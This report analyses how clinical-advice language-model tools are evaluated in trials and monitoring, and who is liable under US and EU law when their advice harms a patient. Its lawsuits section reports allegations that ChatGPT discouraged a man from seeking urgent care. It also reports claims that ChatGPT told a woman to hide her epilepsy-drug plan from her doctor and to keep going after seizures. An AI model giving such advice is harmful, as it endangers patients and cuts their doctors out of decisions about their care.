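*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a change in a treatment plan is easier to attribute to the model than a change in the death rate, though the death rate matters more. The trial recorded only six deaths and 27 hospitalizations, and detecting a modest change in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency care, so it provides no evidence about the situations in which models were unreliable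 on HealthBench.

Results may also differ in other countries. A researcher quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the findings still need testing in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

### Reading the record or seeing the patient

Most of the favourable evidence on AI Consult comes from doctors who read notes about patients they had never met. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used two clinics in Nigeria to test whether this matters. Health workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

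The model's feedback changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written records. Their ratings were much more favourable:

| Change after the model's feedback, same 59 patients | Doctors who read the records | Physicians who examined the patients |
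|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

All the changes in the last column could be due to chance. The researchers picked these patients because the physicians had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change after the revision, so these patients aren't typical. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and the academic doctors, who had more training, may have been right about them. But someone who reads only the record can't know what the health worker overlooked or left out.

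Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and the workers found no more cases of any of the three conditions. Even so, they reported that in 95% of visits the model had helped them provide better care. At Penda, every clinical officer who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care. A hospital that pilots a tool and then asks staff whether it helped will probably get an encouraging answer whether or not patients benefit.

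### What researchers should disclose

TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for studies of language models in health care, calls for authors to report the model's name and version, the prompts, and settings such as the temperature and seed. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether the product it is buying is the one in the study.

The Kenyan trial is better documented than most. Agweyu and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, and they have published the full prompt. Penda will also set up a working copy of the system for outside testers, at a charge of 700 dollars plus up to 500 dollars a month. The model version is still uncertain, because the paper names the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. Either the date is a mistake or some patients received advice from an earlier release.

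The researchers also say that fixed instructions and examples "supported reproducibility", but they report no reruns. One clinical officer in the earlier Penda study complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management". Without reruns, nobody can tell whether those changes came from new information in the record or from chance.

### Releasing first and monitoring afterwards

Some people conclude that regulators should accept less certainty before release and require more monitoring afterwards. The Kenyan evidence supports this view. Live use exposed a speed problem that testing had missed, and the tool's effect depended on coaching that began only after its introduction. Trials are also slow compared with the pace at which models change. *Nature Medicine* accepted the trial's results in June 2026, nearly a year after the last patient enrolled, and the researchers expect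 newer models to do better. Meanwhile, patients who could have benefited from a good tool have to wait.

The FDA is trying this approach in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Companies may ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect real-world data and share it with the agency. The pilot covers devices for some chronic conditions, used within a Medicare payment programme called ACCESS. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* says the FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and to screen out devices that could pose a serious risk. A tool that sets the date for restarting apixaban would probably be screened out.

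The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names a Dexcom programme, chosen in July, as the pilot's first participant. The programme combines glucose monitoring with tailored guidance and "AI insights" for patients as well as their clinicians, so it will provide little evidence about language models that advise doctors on treatment.

The main objection to the pilot is that patients bear the risk while the company gathers the evidence. The FDA states that it hasn't yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses the pilot covers. ArentFox Schiff adds that the agency hasn't specified how much evidence a company needs to join. Companies may also request relief from 21 CFR Parts 50 and 56, which protect people in research through rules on informed consent and ethics review.

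Monitoring can also miss most of what goes wrong. Penda's staff filed 12 reports in ten weeks through a well-established system for reporting safety problems. Over the same period, physicians who read a sample of the notes found treatment errors in about half of visits. Most of those errors presumably did little harm, but relying on staff reports would have missed nearly all of them.

Automatic logs capture much more, as the intensive care unit in Bern found, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the tool helped. If Penda had given AI Consult to everyone and recorded a treatment failure rate of 2.2%, nobody could have said whether that was better or worse than before.

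Monitoring would therefore be strongest if it kept the trial's random assignment. A clinic network could introduce a tool in stages and choose at random which clinicians get it first. Penda has about 100,000 visits every three months, so a network of its size could within a year reach the sample size needed to study hospitalizations and deaths, provided enough patients agreed to take part and the network kept track of them. The network would have to start the study again whenever a new model substantially changed the tool's advice.

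## Who answers when the advice harms a patient, and what must be proved

Trials and monitoring can estimate how many patients a tool harms, but they don't determine who must compensate a patient it has harmed. Suppose the junior doctor follows the advice to hold apixaban for four weeks, and the woman with the ulcer has a stroke on day 19. She sues the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the tool. Under US law, whether anyone can reproduce the model's answer hardly matters to her case against the doctor, but it may matter a great deal to her case against the company.

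### The doctor

Malpractice law varies by state, but a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, that this caused an injury, and that the injury did her harm. When advice harms a patient, the duty and the harm are obvious, so the argument would be about the standard of care and the cause.

The four-week order is in her chart, so the court doesn't need to know what the model said. Expert witnesses would testify about whether a competent doctor who knew about the sealed ulcer could have chosen four weeks. The doctor might win even if most experts preferred seven days, because many states accept a choice that a respectable minority of doctors would make.

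Blaming the software is a weak defence. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. The model's other answers could also hurt the doctor's case. If the hospital stored all five answers, the woman's lawyer would ask why the doctor saw "seven days" four times but followed the one answer that differed.

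To prove causation, the patient has to show that earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented her stroke. In trials, the older blood thinner warfarin cut strokes in people with atrial fibrillation by about 64%. If apixaban works as well for her, treatment would have prevented about 64 of every 100 strokes like hers, which meets the standard because it is more than half. If the figure were 45%, she would lose under the traditional rule, although some states award damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. The doctor's lawyers would also argue that restarting the drug earlier might have made the ulcer bleed again.

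### The hospital

If the hospital employs the junior doctor, it usually has to pay for the doctor's negligence, as it does for any employee's. In many states the patient could also claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the tool. Her expert might cite the Joint Commission's non-binding guidance on local validation as evidence of what careful hospitals do.

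She would then have to show that proper testing would have protected her. If the hospital had run a case like hers through the tool once, it would have had a 20% chance of seeing "four weeks". Ten runs would have raised that to 89%. The hospital could still argue that it would have kept using the tool and relied on its doctors to catch the error.

### The company

She could accuse the company of ordinary negligence, or bring a product liability claim, which in some forms doesn't require proof of carelessness. American law recognizes three kinds of product defect:

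- In a manufacturing defect, one item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack in it.
- In a design defect, the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous.
- In a warning defect, the company fails to tell users about a risk.

A court would probably see one bad answer in five as a question of design, even though it looks a little like one cracked bottle in a batch. The same software produced all five answers, and it drew words at random because the company had set it up that way.

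In many states, proving a design defect means showing that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. The patient has a good candidate, because a tool that took the majority answer from five runs would have recommended seven days about 94% of the time. But her expert can show this only by running the model many times. A single stored answer proves only that the tool made a mistake, which doesn't establish a defect, since every tool makes some mistakes. A court can order the company to let her expert test the model, if the company still has that version.

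In a failure-to-warn claim, the company's duty is generally to warn the doctor, not the patient. The patient could argue that the company should have told the doctor how often the advice changed between runs. The doctor would probably be glad to testify that they would have called a specialist if they had been warned.

The company has two strong replies. The first is that its advice is information, which American courts have been reluctant to treat as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim that readers of a mushroom guide brought against its publisher after eating a poisonous species. Courts may treat chatbots differently. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The woman would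 therefore do better to challenge the random sampling than the sentence about four weeks.

The company could also reply that the doctor was supposed to check the advice. If the product is exempt from the FDA's device rules, the exemption depends on the doctor being able to check it. The patient could answer that people often accept wrong advice, especially when a source seems to support it, and that a company should design for mistakes it can foresee. She could cite the experiments on doctors' reliance as evidence.

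### What doctors and developers want

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change these rules. In November 2026, it called for federal and state laws that would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA thinks an organization that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

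Two weeks earlier, the AMA had set out how to divide duties among physicians, developers and health care organizations. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argued physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control. In one of its examples, AI makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs.

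Vaidya reported that provider groups asked the FDA in October to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, also asked for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The American Hospital Association (2025) had already urged the FDA to set standards for how vendors and developers measure their devices' performance after deployment, with stricter standards for riskier devices.

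The providers have a good point about variation between runs, which a company can measure far more easily than a doctor on a ward can. But a liability shield for doctors would leave the woman with nothing if she couldn't prove a design defect. It would also invite a dispute about what "as intended" means. The FDA exempts some tools because doctors can check their reasoning, so a doctor who used one without checking might not qualify for protection.

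Developers have mostly used contracts to limit their liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. OpenAI's usage policies, as updated in October 2025, forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Its consumer terms from the same period capped damages at the greater of 100 dollars or the customer's fees for the past year.

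The woman never agreed to these terms, so a damages cap in the hospital's contract wouldn't normally limit what she can claim. The Alabama case shows that a contract can still weaken her claim by helping to establish that the decision belonged to the doctor. A contract can also include an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital might end up paying for a vendor's mistake. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets such clauses.

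In comments to the FDA, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, asked the agency to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk, Bettelheim reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. Such oversight is sensible for safety, but it also means a doctor can still be blamed if the advice harms a patient.

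### Lawsuits, insurers and juries

Several people have sued OpenAI over medical advice that ChatGPT gave directly to patients. Scott Winters, of Florida, sued in July 2026. He says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care before doctors treated him for a life-threatening clot in his lungs (The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026)). He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

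Ronen Arbel, a research leader at the Israeli health organization Clalit, said of the case that the chatbot can give a different answer each time because of how the model works (Gueta, 2026, ynet, in Hebrew). If OpenAI reran Winters's questions and got the answer that he should go to hospital, that wouldn't show what answer he originally received.

In another case, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle say she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug. They allege it told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even after she had seizures (Gueta, ynet, November 2026). OpenAI said newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention. A third suit claims that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health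 crisis*).

These are allegations, not findings, and they are only a rough guide to the woman's case because no clinician came between the chatbot and the patient. How courts will treat a language model's advice to a doctor seems largely untested. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, and that different parties are responsible in different cases.

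Insurers have started to limit their exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, released optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The clauses aren't for malpractice policies, but they could affect whether a small product maker can pay a judgment. It is still sensible for doctors to check their malpractice cover before using medical AI, as a team led by the law professor W. Nicholson Price advised some years ago (AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*).

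Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI's output affects how people judge a doctor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three quarters sided with the patient if an AI tool had spotted the bleed, compared with half if the AI had missed it too. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that accepting an AI's advice to give standard care reduced a doctor's perceived liability, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection.

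Neither experiment tested a language model that can give different answers to the same question. With such a tool, juries could judge two equally careful doctors differently because one happened to get the right answer and overrode it.

### Easier claims in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, will soon make claims against companies easier. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* calls it the most sweeping reform of European product liability law in four decades. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older tools stay under the old rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, and replacing the foundation model might count as a substantial modification.

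If the woman were in a European hospital, she would have to prove a defect, her injury and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company under the directive to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. That could include logs, test results and measurements of how often the advice changes.

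The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these applies:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The second ground could matter a great deal for language models, because the EU's medical device regulation already requires software to be "designed to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". A patient could argue that a tool whose treatment advice changes one time in five breaks that rule, and ask the court to presume a defect. The company would reply that the tool is intended to offer suggestions for a doctor to check, and that some variation is compatible with that use. This is probably the closest current law comes to making repeatability itself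 an issue in a patient's claim.

The directive's preamble also says the second ground covers products that lack legally required logging functions. The AI Act's logging duty for medical devices doesn't apply until August 2028, so this route may be of little use before then.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the woman shows that it is likely but, even after the disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. The preamble lists explaining the inner workings of an AI system as one example, so she wouldn't need to prove why the model chose "four weeks". The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the stroke would have happened anyway.

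The directive also weakens two defences that work well in the United States. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and it still owes her the full amount if a doctor's carelessness contributed to the injury. It would have to pay her and then try to recover some of the money from the hospital. The foundation model company may also be liable if its model was a defective component.

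But the directive has gaps. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company that sells a literature-search assistant might argue that its product is like the newspaper, but that argument is weaker for a tool that reads a patient's chart and calculates a recommendation for her.

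The directive also doesn't cover carelessness by doctors or hospitals, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

Member states must write the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Northern Ireland must adopt it too (CMS, *Transposition Time*). If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the patient's rights could still depend on the country of treatment.

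### What a rerun adds to a log

In court, a stored log would establish what the doctor typed and what the tool answered that day. Rerunning the same version would show how often the tool gives that advice and what affects it. Reruns could also test whether using the majority answer from several runs would have avoided the error, which matters for the patient's claim that the tool was defectively designed.

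None of this requires the tool to give identical outputs each time, because the rate of bad answers is good evidence of how it behaves, just as crash tests are for a car. American federal courts admit expert evidence only if the method is reliable, so her expert would have to show that the model version, settings and input matched those that produced the original answer. A repeatable tool would make it quicker to confirm that answer, but the expert would still have to test similar charts to see whether the error was part of a pattern.

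Rerunning the model is much weaker evidence when there is no log of the original conversation. Suppose the doctor used a chatbot on a personal phone and says it recommended four weeks. If the conversation is still in the chat history, the court could order the doctor to hand it over. If it isn't, and 200 reruns never produce "four weeks", the chatbot probably gives that answer less than 1.5% of the time when asked the question used in the reruns, and the doctor's claim looks doubtful. The doctor may still have worded the question differently.

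If no log or working copy of the model exists, the patient can still sue the doctor over the order in her chart. Her product liability claim under American law would probably fail, because she couldn't prove what the tool's output had been or how often it was wrong. Courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence, but usually only if it had reason to expect a lawsuit. A company that retired the old version on schedule, before anyone complained, would probably face no penalty.

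In Europe, the presumption for technically difficult cases might help the patient, but she would still need some evidence that the tool gave the advice and was likely defective. If nobody kept a log, she couldn't obtain one through disclosure.

The missing record would also harm the hospital and the doctor. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, warns that hospitals are legally exposed if they can't prove human oversight from their logs. Without a record of the advice, the hospital would struggle to recover money from the product maker, and the doctor would have to defend the four-week wait as a personal decision.
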